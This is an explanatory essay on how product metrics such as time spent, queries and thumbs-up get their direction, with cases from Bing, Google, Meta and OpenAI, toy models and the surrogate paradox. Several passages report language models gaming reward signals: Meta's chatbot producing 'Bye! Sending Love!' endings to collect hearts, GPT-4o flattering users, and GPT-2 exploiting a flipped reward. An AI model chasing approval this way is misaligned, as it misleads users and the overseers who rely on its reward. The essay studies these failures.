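# When a product metric points the wrong way, and how wellbeing is measured in consumer AI products

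## What a metric is and what its direction means

A product metric is a number that a company computes from what people do or say while using a product, and uses to judge or steer that product. Typical inputs are minutes in an app, messages sent and stars awarded. Every metric in use has a direction, or sign, which is plus if the company counts a rise as better and minus if it counts a rise as worse. People have to choose the direction because it can't be computed from the data alone.

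Suppose two people open the same chatbot on the same evening. One pastes in a blood test, asks what the figures mean and leaves after two minutes. The other stays for three hours. The logged times don't show which of them the chatbot helped. The person with the blood test may have left because she understood the results and knew what to ask her doctor, or because the answer was useless and she gave up. The other may have worked through a chapter of statistics, or may have stayed up later than intended. A team that counts more time as better in effect scores the long visit ninety times as high as the short one, and a team that counts less time as better favors the short visit, but neither team knows from the times alone which visit was more useful.

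The lab result example comes from OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), which lists it among examples of helpful use. OpenAI writes that it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for than about time or clicks, and that less time in the product often means the product worked. The post states this as an intention and gives no way to measure whether people did what they came for. It does keep one metric for which higher is better, whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which OpenAI reads as evidence of usefulness.

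Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, put the ambiguity of time spent into algebra. Their user is two decision-makers in one body. The impulsive one takes the next item whenever the current item appeals to it, which happens with probability p. The reflective one gets an average value v from each item, gives up W by not doing something else, and after each item still wants more with probability q. If the visit is worth making at all, then

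expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both lines, the left-hand term covers the items the user sees while she still wants the content, and the right-hand term covers those she takes after she has had enough. These extra items lengthen the session but reduce the net benefit. Take v = 2 and W = 1. With q = 0.9 and p = 0, the average session runs to ten items and the net benefit is 10. With q = 5/6 and p = 0.8, the average session also runs to ten items, but she wants only six of them and the net benefit is 2. A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish these two cases. The platform in this model aims only to make its users happy, so it can make this mistake without being greedy. The model cannot show how common either kind of session is among real users, which would require data on something other than session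 length.

### From a log to a changed product

User activity leads to product changes in four steps. First, software logs events, such as a message sent or a window closed. An analyst then turns the events into a metric by deciding what to count, for which people and over what period. Next, someone makes the metric an objective by choosing which direction counts as better and how much the metric matters relative to others. Finally, people or programs change the product to improve the objective. Before the third step, the metric only describes what happened, and a mistake about its meaning does little harm.

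Most of these metrics fall into two groups. An *engagement metric* measures use, such as the number of messages per user per day. A *satisfaction metric* measures expressed approval, such as the share of answers that get a thumbs-up. Companies mostly use both as *proxies*, measurable quantities that stand in for a good that nobody can measure directly. For instance, a company may count thumbs-up because it can't directly measure whether its answers really helped.

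Clicks and replies show most clearly how far a proxy can drift from the value it stands for. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, point out that a person may reply to a post out of anger, click on an item only to find out what it is, or watch a video out of temptation. They therefore treat value as a hidden variable and estimate the probability that a user valued an item from everything she did with it. On Twitter's data, a retweet was stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply was stronger evidence than a click. The estimate still needs an anchor, so they assumed that a user who pressed the "See less often" button did not value the tweet. This assumption is reasonable, but they could not have derived it from the data.

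Once a metric has a direction, it can influence the product in two ways. In one, people use it to choose between versions of the product. They run an *A/B test*, an experiment that assigns users at random to two versions, so that any systematic difference in the metrics comes from the difference between the versions. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) reports that most teams at Microsoft compute hundreds of metrics for each experiment but base their decision on a handful. The deciding metric, or weighted set of metrics, is the *overall evaluation criterion*. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test of six designs for a house-search box on Microsoft's property site, with average revenue per user as the criterion. The winning design raised revenue by almost 10%. A *guardrail metric* need not improve but must not get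 much worse. Page load time is a guardrail on Microsoft's news site, where a new feature may slow the page slightly but not by a lot.

The test works the same way for chatbots, but with different metrics. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

An A/B test cannot pick a winner until someone has decided which direction counts as an improvement for each metric. For this reason, Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, who work on experiments at Spotify, use one-sided statistical tests in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024). In their example, a team tries to increase the minutes of music played, with minutes of podcasts as a guardrail so that the gain does not come out of podcast listening. The team also tracks the share of users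 who experience a crash, which everyone agrees should not rise. Treating more music minutes as an improvement, however, depends on a belief about listeners. *Online Evaluation for Effective Web Service Development* (2018) makes the general point when it describes the overall evaluation criterion as a behaviour metric "assumed to correlate with the quality of the service".

An algorithm can also raise the number by itself, as the ranking model in a social feed does. X has published the code that orders its feed. According to PPC Land, a marketing trade site, the model estimates how likely a user is to react to each post in various ways, such as liking it, sharing it, lingering on it, muting its author or reporting it. The code multiplies each probability by a weight, positive for welcome reactions and negative for unwelcome ones, and combines the results into a score. The direction of each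 metric is therefore the sign of its weight. The Knight First Amendment Institute, writing about an earlier release of Twitter's code, noted that predicted negative feedback carried a high weight and that platforms often change such weights.

Chatbot developers use a *reward signal*, the score that reinforcement learning trains a model to raise. The model writes several answers to a prompt, each answer gets a score, and an update to the model makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from a program that predicts whether a user will like an answer. Developers usually combine several signals, for correctness or safety as well as approval, and OpenAI says their relative weights shape the trained model's behaviour.

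Meta has used one metric both to train a model and to evaluate it in an A/B test. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a classifier on a million examples to predict when they would. The prediction became a reward signal alside two others, for helpfulness and for safety. Meta trained three versions of the model, with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on the heart signal, and then ran an A/B test on real users. Hearts rose by 9.7% with a weight of 0.1 and by 28% with a weight of 0.3.

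Only about one answer in a thousand gets a heart. Han and colleagues chose hearts as a metric partly because they are easy to interpret, and partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. Ten percentage points more hearts on the first day went with 8% higher odds of staying. The researchers therefore chose a satisfaction metric partly for its correlation with an engagement metric, and neither measures whether anyone got help. They say that they do not claim to optimise users' true satisfaction.

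The two routes differ in how much a person can catch. After an A/B test, someone looks at the results and can still reject the winner. In Meta's training run, the model wrote four candidate answers at a time and the software kept the best-scoring one, in batches of 128, for about 10,000 steps. No one reads that many answers, so an error in the direction of a reward signal affects the model's behaviour before anyone has a product to look at.

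### Three faults, and noise

A *reversed sign* is a coding error that makes a program do the opposite of what everyone agrees it should do with a metric. Schultzberg and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that every metric improves when it increases. Under that convention, someone must reverse the sign of the share of users with a crash before it enters the calculation. If they forget, the system recommends versions that crash more. Likewise, a ranking formula missing the minus sign in front of predicted reports would promote posts that people are likely to report. Correcting the line of code is enough to fix the error, because people already agree on what they want for users.

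A metric has a *misjudged direction* when the code works as intended but people were wrong about what a rise or a fall meant. On the MSN home page, a team moved a block of links from near the bottom to a higher position, and the block's click-through rate, the share of displays that lead to a click, dropped by 40%. A rise in click-through rate is normally counted as good, so the change looked like a failure. But as Dmitriev and colleagues explain, clicks on the block had gone up by 74%, and displays by 200%, because many more people now saw it. They judged the result good, in part because revenue had increased. A harmful change can just as easily look like a success, as when a bug that made Bing's search results worse raised both queries and revenue. The meaning of a rise can also depend on the time horizon. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* gives the example of a price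 rise, which is likely to bring in more money during the test and lose customers afterwards. Finding these errors takes evidence about what users were doing and why, which debugging does not provide.

The third fault is a *direction that stops holding*. The plus was right when the team chose it, and then the optimisation itself, or a different set of users, made it wrong. Meta's hearts illustrate the part that optimisation plays. People often give a heart to close a pleasant conversation, so at the outset a heart was some evidence that the conversation had been pleasant. Under heavier optimisation the model began to produce repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", which attracted hearts without making anything better for the user. (OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 after a related failure, in which approval rewarded flattery.)

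Kleinberg and colleagues derive the same shape from their model for content that becomes both harder to put down and somewhat more valuable per item. If the value rises enough, session length and net benefit at first increase together. Past a certain point, session length keeps rising while benefit falls, and benefit reaches zero at the setting that maximises length. Slightly beyond that setting, the user quits altogether. Someone who tracked only session length would see steady improvement until the user suddenly left.

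A metric's direction can also be wrong for some people even when it is right for most. In Kleinberg's terms, the pull between impulse and reflection differs from person to person. At Microsoft, Dmitriev and colleagues often saw changes that affected groups of users differently, and they warn that a feature can improve the average experience while substantially hurting one group. The average will not reveal that harm, even if the metric's direction is correct for most users.

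*Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) distinguishes a metric's sensitivity, its ability to detect a real effect, from its directionality, whether it moves the right way. A noisy metric lacks sensitivity. In one MSN experiment, page views per user rose by 0.5%, a change that would matter to the business, but the margin of error was about 5% either way, and the experiment could reliably detect only changes of 7.8% or more. Noise can also produce a false success. A key satisfaction metric at Bing once improved with a p-value of 0.029, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large about three times in a hundred. When the team repeated the experiment with twice the traffic, the improvement disappeared. More users or a second run will usually fix noise, but if the metric points the wrong way, they only make the team more confident in the wrong decision.

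### Stated goals, behaviour and later judgement

A metric's direction is wrong only relative to some standard. A natural one is the user's stated goals, meaning what she says she wants from a product before she uses it or when it isn't competing for her attention. Examples are "Explain this blood test" and "half an hour and no more". Stated goals are distinct from what she does in the moment, which the product logs, and from her later judgement, when she knows how things turned out.

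A user's behavior can suggest a different preference from the one she would state. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes a listener who wants calm music while working. She picks the first piece, the platform plays one piece after another from there, and impulse largely determines how long she listens. The platform earns more the longer she listens. Her own account of what she wanted at nine in the morning would differ from what her listening record suggests.

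Kleinberg and colleagues give a more everyday example, in which a party guest empties a bowl of crisps while hoping that the host will put the bowl somewhere else. A host who goes by the guest's behaviour refills it. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would have welcomed the refill, so behaviour is sometimes a good guide to what people want. Kleinberg and colleagues count a person's reflective preferences as the actual ones in their model. They acknowledge that this is a stipulation, and one can dispute it. People state goals that they think they ought to have. They also change their minds for good reasons. The woman with the blood test may find, two minutes in, that her real worry is a different one, and stay for an hour without regretting it.

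Later judgement benefits from hindsight, but only about what the person has found out. Suppose the chatbot tells her that the result is nothing to worry about. She is relieved and gives a thumbs-up. A week later her doctor points out a value that the answer overlooked, and she would now withdraw the thumbs-up. If she had never seen the doctor, she would still mistakenly think the answer was good. OpenAI draws part of this distinction when it says it is trying to measure long-term usefulness as well as whether people liked an answer in the moment.

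When users' behaviour, goals and later judgements conflict, which should prevail depends on how one understands wellbeing. In practice, companies tend to choose based on cost. Their logs record every user's behaviour at almost no expense, but they have to ask users about their goals and later judgements.

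## How a metric is given its direction

### A sign flipped in training

In 2019 a code change at OpenAI reversed the sign of a reward signal, and for a whole training run a language model learned to write the kind of text that raters had been told to mark lowest. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019) were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. Raters compared four continuations of a passage and picked the best. A second program, the reward model, learned from these picks to score any continuation. OpenAI had told raters to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful.

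A model that chases such a score and nothing else soon stops writing English. In one run with an automatic positivity score and nothing to hold the model back, it produced "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty from the score:

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the model being trained gives to the text, ρ is the probability that the original model gave to it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The log term is large when the model being trained is much more likely than the original model to write the text. Its average over the output of the model being trained is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. Since the original model learned from ordinary prose, the penalty keeps the text natural.

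According to Ziegler and colleagues, flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text, but this bug flipped the sign of the penalty as well. The likeliest reading is that one reversal put a minus in front of the whole of R. That alone would have turned the penalty into a bonus for unnatural text. The other reversal, on the penalty, turned the bonus back into a penalty. Invented scores for three continuations, with β = 0.1, show the effect:

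| Continuation | r | log(π/ρ) | Intended: r − β log(π/ρ) | Whole reward negated: −r + β log(π/ρ) | Penalty flipped as well: −r − β log(π/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent and cheerful | 2 | 10 | **1** | −1 | −3 |
| Fluent and explicit | −3 | 10 | −4 | 4 | **2** |
| Gibberish | 0 | 200 | −20 | **20** | −20 |

The highest score in each column is in bold. The intended formula favours the cheerful text, and negating the whole reward favours gibberish. Flipping the penalty's sign as well favours fluent text of the kind that raters liked least. The real model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit continuations, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets a worker stop the assembly line, so that any rater who saw such output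 could halt training.

A few lines of that output were enough to show that something had gone wrong, but the same project also produced an error that was much harder to see. The researchers trained the model to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, again using raters' picks. The model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, yet raters preferred its summaries to ones written by people in 84% of comparisons for news and 96% for Reddit. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the announcement of the work, suggests that raters in a hurry picked summaries that copied because copied text is quick to check.

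The researchers thought the human summaries captured the message better, but copying kept summaries accurate. After training, 29 of 30 news summaries contained only claims that the article supported, compared with 6 of 30 before. Whether a rise in raters' approval was an improvement therefore depended on what one wanted from a summary. The code had no errors, and the researchers had to count copied sentences and reread the summaries to find out what the approval meant.

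### More queries from worse results

The Bing bug mentioned earlier, which made search results worse, is one of these harder cases. Kohavi and colleagues report that distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People who didn't find what they wanted searched again, and they clicked on more ads because the ads now looked relevant next to the results. Bing's executives had set two long-term goals, a larger share of all search queries and more revenue per search. Kohavi and colleagues point out that if a gain on such numbers within an experiment reliably meant progress, Bing would make its results worse on purpose.

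To find out what had gone wrong, they split the number of queries into three factors:

distinct queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

"Distinct" means that an immediate repeat of the same query within half an hour doesn't count again. A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity.

Users per month has no good or bad direction in an A/B test, because the experimenters decide how many people see each version. If the numbers differ from the plan, the likely cause is a bug. A rise in sessions per user counts as good, on the reasoning that satisfied people come back, and Kohavi and colleagues made this metric a key component of Bing's overall evaluation criterion. A rise in distinct queries per session counts as bad, because a search engine should let people finish a task quickly, with few queries. The metric uses sessions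 in place of tasks because software can't easily tell where one task ends and the next begins.

The total can be misleading. In an invented example, the average user starts 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each. A bug makes the results worse, and some time later people begin to leave. In another version, an improvement has the opposite effect.

| | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Queries per user | Change |
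|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 2.0 | 20 | |
| Bug, at first | 10 | 2.2 | 22 | up 10% |
| Bug, after users drift away | 8 | 2.2 | 17.6 | down 12% |
| Improvement, at first | 10 | 1.8 | 18 | down 10% |
| Improvement, after users return more often | 12 | 1.8 | 21.6 | up 8% |

A team that ran a short test and counted queries would launch the bug and reject the improvement. If it measured sessions per user instead, it would see no difference until people had changed their habits. If it also measured queries per session, and counted a fall as good, it would get the right answer from the start.

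Treating more sessions per user as better depends on a belief about why users return. Someone who fails to find a plumber at noon and tries again in the evening has started two sessions because of one failure. Kohavi and colleagues also assume that better search will eventually attract more users, which a controlled experiment can't measure. They give a reason for each metric's direction, but a team can also check a direction against past experiments it already knows were good or bad for users.

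### Queries as a goal at Google

In 2019 managers at Google argued over whether more queries should count as success. Ben Gomes, who ran Google Search until 2020, described the dispute when he testified in the US government's antitrust case against the company. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023) contains his testimony and passages from his emails. Gomes said he had never liked queries as a measure of growth, because some changes that are good for users reduce the number of queries. The ads team had a reason to care about queries, since more of them meant more revenue. In February 2019 its managers declared a "code yellow" (Google's name for an urgent problem) over search revenue and named slow query growth as one of the causes.

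The email thread *Re: Getting ridiculous* (Gomes, released 2023) dates from the same month. Google had planned a company-wide goal of raising commercial queries by 2% that year. Shashi Thakur, who led much of the engineering for search, warned that helping people shop more efficiently could reduce queries in the short term, even if they used Google more in the end. He compared search to a shopping mall, where each store is a task, each product viewed is a query and each purchase is an ad click. The mall's owners want people to come back often, but people who find things quickly will look at fewer products per visit.

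The growth figure did disappear from the published goals, but for an unrelated reason: a colleague feared it would leak and raise investors' expectations. The search team still had to reach an agreement with the ads team. Nick Fox, the head of product for search, proposed pursuing changes that raised queries, such as helping people resume an earlier shopping task, and not counting it against the goal when a change made shopping more efficient. His rule would still have treated more queries as better, but excluded the cases where that was wrong. Thakur objected that the two kinds of change work against each other, in the same product and for the same users.

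In March 2019 Prabhakar Raghavan, who later succeeded Gomes as head of search, wrote to him that the year's plan would need drastic steps on queries. Gomes drafted an annoyed reply, and *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* (The Star, 2023) quotes the draft's list of easy ways to get more queries at users' expense: turn off spelling correction and ranking improvements, and put suggestions for refining the search all over the page. In court Gomes said that Google would never do such things and that he didn't believe he had sent the draft. The draft is better evidence of what he thought at the time, because he wrote it before the lawsuit and was defending the company's record when he testified.

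The draft also says that queries would have "a subtly bad effect as a launch metric" even if the company refused to use harmful tricks. Suppose a team tests a hundred honest ideas and launches those that raise queries. It will tend to drop the ones that answer people's questions at the first attempt.

Gomes and Raghavan eventually agreed on a different metric, semantic user needs. Software groups queries with similar meanings within a visit, so "costume" followed by "Halloween costume" counts as two queries but one need. According to Gomes, this number should rise when Google becomes useful for more kinds of things, even if queries fall. The metric doesn't reward Google for making people search repeatedly for the same thing. But someone who types "Halloween costume", finds nothing and leaves also adds one need. The metric counts needs whether or not Google meets them, so it reflects failed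 searches only if people bring fewer needs to Google afterwards.

Others at the company continued to treat more queries as a good sign. In a May 2019 email (U.S. Department of Justice, 2023), Jerry Dischler of the ads team asked for quick changes known to increase queries. He suggested, among other things, adding space around the search box on a new browser tab to make it more prominent. This change may well have been harmless or even convenient, but nobody could tell from the additional queries alone.

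### Directions that depend on a condition

A metric has a *conditional direction* if a rise or fall is good only when something else is also true. Fewer queries per session can mean that people found the answer at once or that they gave up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore want the number as low as possible "subject to the task being successfully completed".

Suppose that users bring 100 tasks to each of three versions of a search engine. With the existing version they make 200 queries and complete 80 tasks. With version A they make 150 queries and complete 50, and with version B they make 160 and complete 82. A team that always treats fewer queries as better will pick version A, although it leaves half the tasks unfinished. If the team first requires that the number of completed tasks not fall, it will pick version B.

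The team has to look at how many tasks people completed as well as how many queries those tasks took. Counting queries only in completed tasks wouldn't help on its own. If nobody with a hard question can complete their task in version A, only easy questions remain in the calculation. These take few queries, so the average looks even better.

The same ambiguity arises when a search company buys ads to attract users. The company might pay more for ads that start long sessions, but Kohavi and colleagues warn that a session may be long because the ad led to a mediocre page of results and the user was frustrated.

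Clicks are ambiguous too. Search companies call a query *abandoned* if the user clicks on none of the results. They originally treated abandonment as a sign of failure, which was reasonable when a results page consisted mainly of links but became less reasonable as search engines began to put answers on the page itself. Gomes told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that Google licensed sports scores so that people on slow mobile connections could read them without opening another site. A team that counted every abandoned query as a failure would have concluded that this feature made search worse.

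Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, define *good abandonment* as an abandoned query for which the results page met the user's need without a click or a refined query. For example, someone looks up the weather, reads the temperature and puts the phone away. Someone who looks up how to contest a parking fine, sees nothing useful and puts the phone away leaves the same record of one query and no click. The usual measures of satisfaction don't separate the two. Most of them rely on clicks and on dwell time, the time people spend on a page after clicking, as Williams, Kiselava and colleagues (2016) observe in *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*.

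The type of question provides some evidence of whether a user who left without clicking was satisfied. Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues (2016), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, studied pages that display weather, flight or currency information directly, where a satisfied user often has no reason to click. But a user may also leave without clicking because the page shows the wrong currency. Khabsa, Crook and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics*, describe predicting good abandonment, where the user leaves satisfied without clicking, as a hard problem. If a team uses such predictions in its metric to replace a rule that is wrong for some users, some predictions will also be wrong, and the team needs to know how often that happens.

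### Target, guardrail and constraint

The effect of a metric's sign also depends on the metric's role in a decision. A *target* is what the team tries to improve, so a larger gain is better than a smaller one. A *constraint* is a condition that a version has to meet before its gain on the target counts. A *guardrail*, like page load time at Microsoft, doesn't have to improve, but it can't get much worse. People don't always use these words consistently.

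Bing used the same metric in two of these roles. In experiments on search results, sessions per user was a target to increase as much as possible. In experiments on ads, the team tried to raise revenue without reducing engagement metrics such as sessions per user. A new ad format could therefore be rejected for lowering sessions per user, but it got no credit for raising the metric.

Kohavi (2013), in *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing*, describes how the ads team added links beneath each ad to parts of the advertiser's site. Revenue per user went up but the user metrics got worse, probably because the ads took up more of the page. If revenue had been an unconstrained target, the team could have launched the links as they were. Instead it reduced the average number of ads per query until the effect on the user metrics was neutral, and the links still brought in tens of millions of dollars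 more a year. The constraint led to a better design, but it covered only what Bing measured. Users may have disliked the new ads in ways that didn't show in the engagement metrics, or too slightly for the experiment to detect.

Wrongly treating an increase in a metric as good does different damage depending on whether the metric is a target or a guardrail. If queries are a target, a team has a reason to prefer worse results. If they are a guardrail, nobody gains by making results worse, but the rule will block a version that answers questions so well that queries fall by 10%. This second error is easy to overlook because users never see the blocked version, so they don't complain about its absence.

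Teams can also watch a metric without deciding in advance whether a rise is good. Microsoft's experiment system sends an alert, and may stop a test automatically, when a metric unexpectedly rises or falls by a large amount. Dmitriev and colleagues explain that people readily investigate surprising losses but are inclined to accept surprising gains. In the Windows Store, views of one type of page rose by 10% because the pages were blank and people kept reopening them to see whether anything would appear.

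On the MSN home page, a team replaced a button that opened Outlook's website with one that opened the mail program on the user's computer. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the button beside it rose by 27%. But retention and satisfaction metrics showed no significant change, and the increase in clicks on the mail button shrank day by day. Together, these results made confusion a better explanation than enthusiasm. Dmitriev and colleagues believe that some confused users kept clicking the mail button in the hope that it would work as before, and that some may have clicked the neighbouring button to check whether other buttons still worked. The team stopped the experiment midway.

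### The same event in different products

A direction that is right for one product can be wrong for another. If a subscriber stops opening a music app, she has probably lost interest or found a better one, so it makes sense to count her leaving as a bad result. If she stops opening a dating app, she may have met someone, which is what she joined for, or she may have given up after some bad dates. The app's log looks the same in both cases, so the team has to ask people why they are leaving. Some won't answer, and those who leave happy may be more willing to explain than those who leave disappointed.

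A course of digital therapy has a planned end, so its log is more informative. In a six-session insomnia program, a patient who stops after the second session has dropped out, while one who stops after the sixth has finished. A metric that rewards continued use would count both as losses and would favour a program that never ends. Counting completed courses is better, but completion is still only a proxy for better sleep, since a patient may drop out because she already sleeps well, or complete all six sessions and sleep no better.

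General-purpose assistants are harder to judge because one product serves many purposes. The same person may want a short visit to have a blood test explained and, later that day, twenty minutes of conversation to practise Spanish.

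## How optimisation can reverse a measure that started out right

A team can check a metric against real users, find that it points the right way, and still make people worse off by raising it. Suppose an accurate survey shows that people who spend more time in a product tend to benefit more from it. The survey compares different users of the product as it is. It doesn't show what will happen to those users if the team changes the product to make them stay longer, and that change could make them benefit less.

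### Time spent in an invented product

Let H be how much a product helps a user, and P how strongly it pulls her to carry on when she would rather stop. Both make her visits longer, but only the help does her any good:

time spent: S = H + 2P

wellbeing: W = H − P

(In Kleinberg's formulas W stood for what a user gives up by staying. Here it is wellbeing.)

H and P vary independently across users, with variances of 4 and 1. The covariance of time and wellbeing is then 4 − 2 = 2, the variance of time is 4 + 4 = 8, and the variance of wellbeing is 4 + 1 = 5. The correlation is 2/√(8 × 5), or about +0.32, so time spent predicts wellbeing weakly but in the right direction. For a user whose time is 4 units above average, the best straight-line prediction is wellbeing 1 unit above average.

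Now the team changes the product, which raises help by h and pull by p for everyone. The total size of the change is fixed by h² + p² = 1, so help and pull are equally hard to raise. The table compares three ways to divide the change between them.

| The team's aim | h | p | Change in time spent | Change in wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most time spent | 0.45 | 0.89 | +2.24 | −0.45 |
| Most help | 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
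| Most wellbeing | 0.71 | −0.71 | −0.71 | +1.41 |

A team that maximises time puts twice as much into pull as into help, because a unit of pull adds twice as much time. A step of length one in that direction, (1, 2)/√5, raises time by 2.24 and lowers wellbeing by 0.45. The team would reject the change that would help users most, because it shortens their visits.

The assumption that does the work is the budget. The harm from pull was there all along, and the correlation was positive anyway, because users differ much more in how far the product helps them than in how far it pulls them. The team's budget has different proportions. To see how much this matters, let a and b stand for how easily the team can change help and pull, so that the budget becomes h²/a + p²/b = 1. Maximising time then changes wellbeing by

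(a − 2b)/√(a + 4b)

With a = b = 1, the result is the loss of 0.45. With a = 4 and b = 1, the same proportions as the variances among users, it is a gain of 0.71. The correlation predicts the right sign if the team can change help and pull in roughly the same proportions as they vary among users, and there is no general reason to expect this. Users differ in H because they bring different problems to the product, while engineering determines what the team can easily change. For example, a new notification may take a week to build, and better answers may take a year.

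The formula also suggests how a metric can start out right and go wrong later. A young product has plenty of obvious faults, so help is easy to add and a is large. As the team fixes the faults, a shrinks. Once help is less than twice as easy to change as pull, further increases in time spent leave users worse off, even though the team is still following the same metric in the same way.

### The surrogate paradox

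Medical researchers face the same problem when an outcome takes years to observe. They often measure a *surrogate end point* instead, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) introduced the term *surrogate paradox* for cases in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Knowing the direction of those two effects is therefore not enough to tell whether the treatment improves the outcome.

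The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the standard example. Some people have frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, and doctors hoped that drugs which suppressed these beats would prevent sudden deaths. The trial assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after a drug had suppressed their irregular beats, so the treatment would have looked successful if irregular beats were all the trial measured. Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, gives the final count for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia killed 43 patients in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group.

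A treatment can produce this result if it also affects the outcome other than through the surrogate. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes a treatment that prolongs life by improving the surrogate but is also toxic. If the toxicity grows in step with the benefit, the surrogate can improve without any gain in survival. Autoplay in a video app could work like this by increasing the minutes watched while also reducing the user's sleep.

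Sometimes the surrogate never caused the outcome. Healthy people may have steadier heartbeats and also live longer, in which case steadying the heartbeat doesn't change their health. Similarly, help from the invented product increases both wellbeing and time spent using it, but the time itself has no effect on wellbeing.

Averages can mislead even without a bypass or a shared cause. Suppose half of an app's users scroll at night and the other half study. A new feature adds 30 minutes to the night scrollers' weekly use, and each extra minute lowers their wellbeing by 1 point. The feature gets in the way of studying, so the other half use the app for 10 fewer minutes, and each lost minute lowers their wellbeing by 3 points. Averaged across all users, the feature adds 10 minutes and an extra minute raises wellbeing by 1 point, yet every user loses 30 points.

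The surrogate paradox cannot arise if the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate and never worsens the surrogate for anyone, and if a better surrogate never leaves anyone worse off. A correlation between the surrogate and the outcome doesn't establish the last condition, because a shared cause could produce it. These conditions are stricter than necessary. For instance, a treatment that also helps people in ways that don't involve the surrogate does no damage. In *Novel criteria to exclude the surrogate paradox and their optimalities*, Yin, Liu and colleagues derive criteria that researchers can check against observed data. For a product team, the first condition is probably the hardest to meet, because few changes to an app affect people's lives only through the number of minutes they spend in it.

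### When a longer session is worth less

The CAST researchers could count deaths, but a platform often has only its users' behaviour to go on. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, two sessions of equal length can differ greatly in value to the user, and so can two changes that lengthen sessions equally. As before, p measures how hard the content is to put down, q how likely her reflective side is to want more after each item, and v the value of an item while she wants it. Each item again takes time that would be worth 1 unit to her elsewhere. The table compares an invented app with three possible successors.

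| Version | p | q | v | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Richer: she wants more of it | 0.5 | 0.8 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Padded: it takes longer to get what she came for | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Stickier: harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3 | 6 | 0 |

All three successors double session length, but the richer one triples the user's benefit, the padded one halves it, and the sticky one reduces it to zero.

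Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in this model, the content with the longest sessions can be worse for the user than the best available content only if it is harder to put down (the sticky version) or holds her interest for longer while giving her less per item (the padded version). Their example of the padded version is a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have done. Compulsion therefore isn't necessary for the error, and a chatbot that spreads a simple answer over six messages would also produce it.

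Looking at session lengths in more detail doesn't help distinguish the three successors. The total number of items depends on p and q in the same way, so swapping their values leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged, including the share of very long ones. The value v doesn't affect this distribution, provided that the user still comes. An A/B test with ten million users would show the same improvement for all three successors.

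The team can learn more by making a product change whose effect on the user it thinks it understands. A prompt to take a break, for example, gives the user's reflective side a chance to decide. She will carry on if she still wants more, but will probably leave if she was only there on impulse. A sharp drop in use after such prompts therefore suggests that p is high. Kleinberg and colleagues note that this conclusion depends on the designer's idea of what the prompt does, which the data cannot supply. Surveys can also help, because they add information other than behaviour in the app.

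The model also contains conditions under which maximising engagement is fairly safe: nothing on the platform is very hard to put down, and all items are worth about the same. If p is never above α, and every item's value is within β of some typical value v₀, then the user's loss from the platform's choosing the longest sessions is at most

2β × (session length at the best setting) + α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α)

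If α and β are both 0.05, the typical value is 3 and a session has six items at the best setting, the loss is at most 0.76 out of a benefit of roughly 12. If α is 0.8, the second term alone exceeds 12, so the guarantee is useless. A platform would have to know p and v to tell which situation it is in, but it can't observe either.

### When Goodhart's law does active harm

People often explain such failures with *Goodhart's law*. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A measure could cease to be good by becoming useless or, much more seriously, by becoming harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) work out when each happens in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*.

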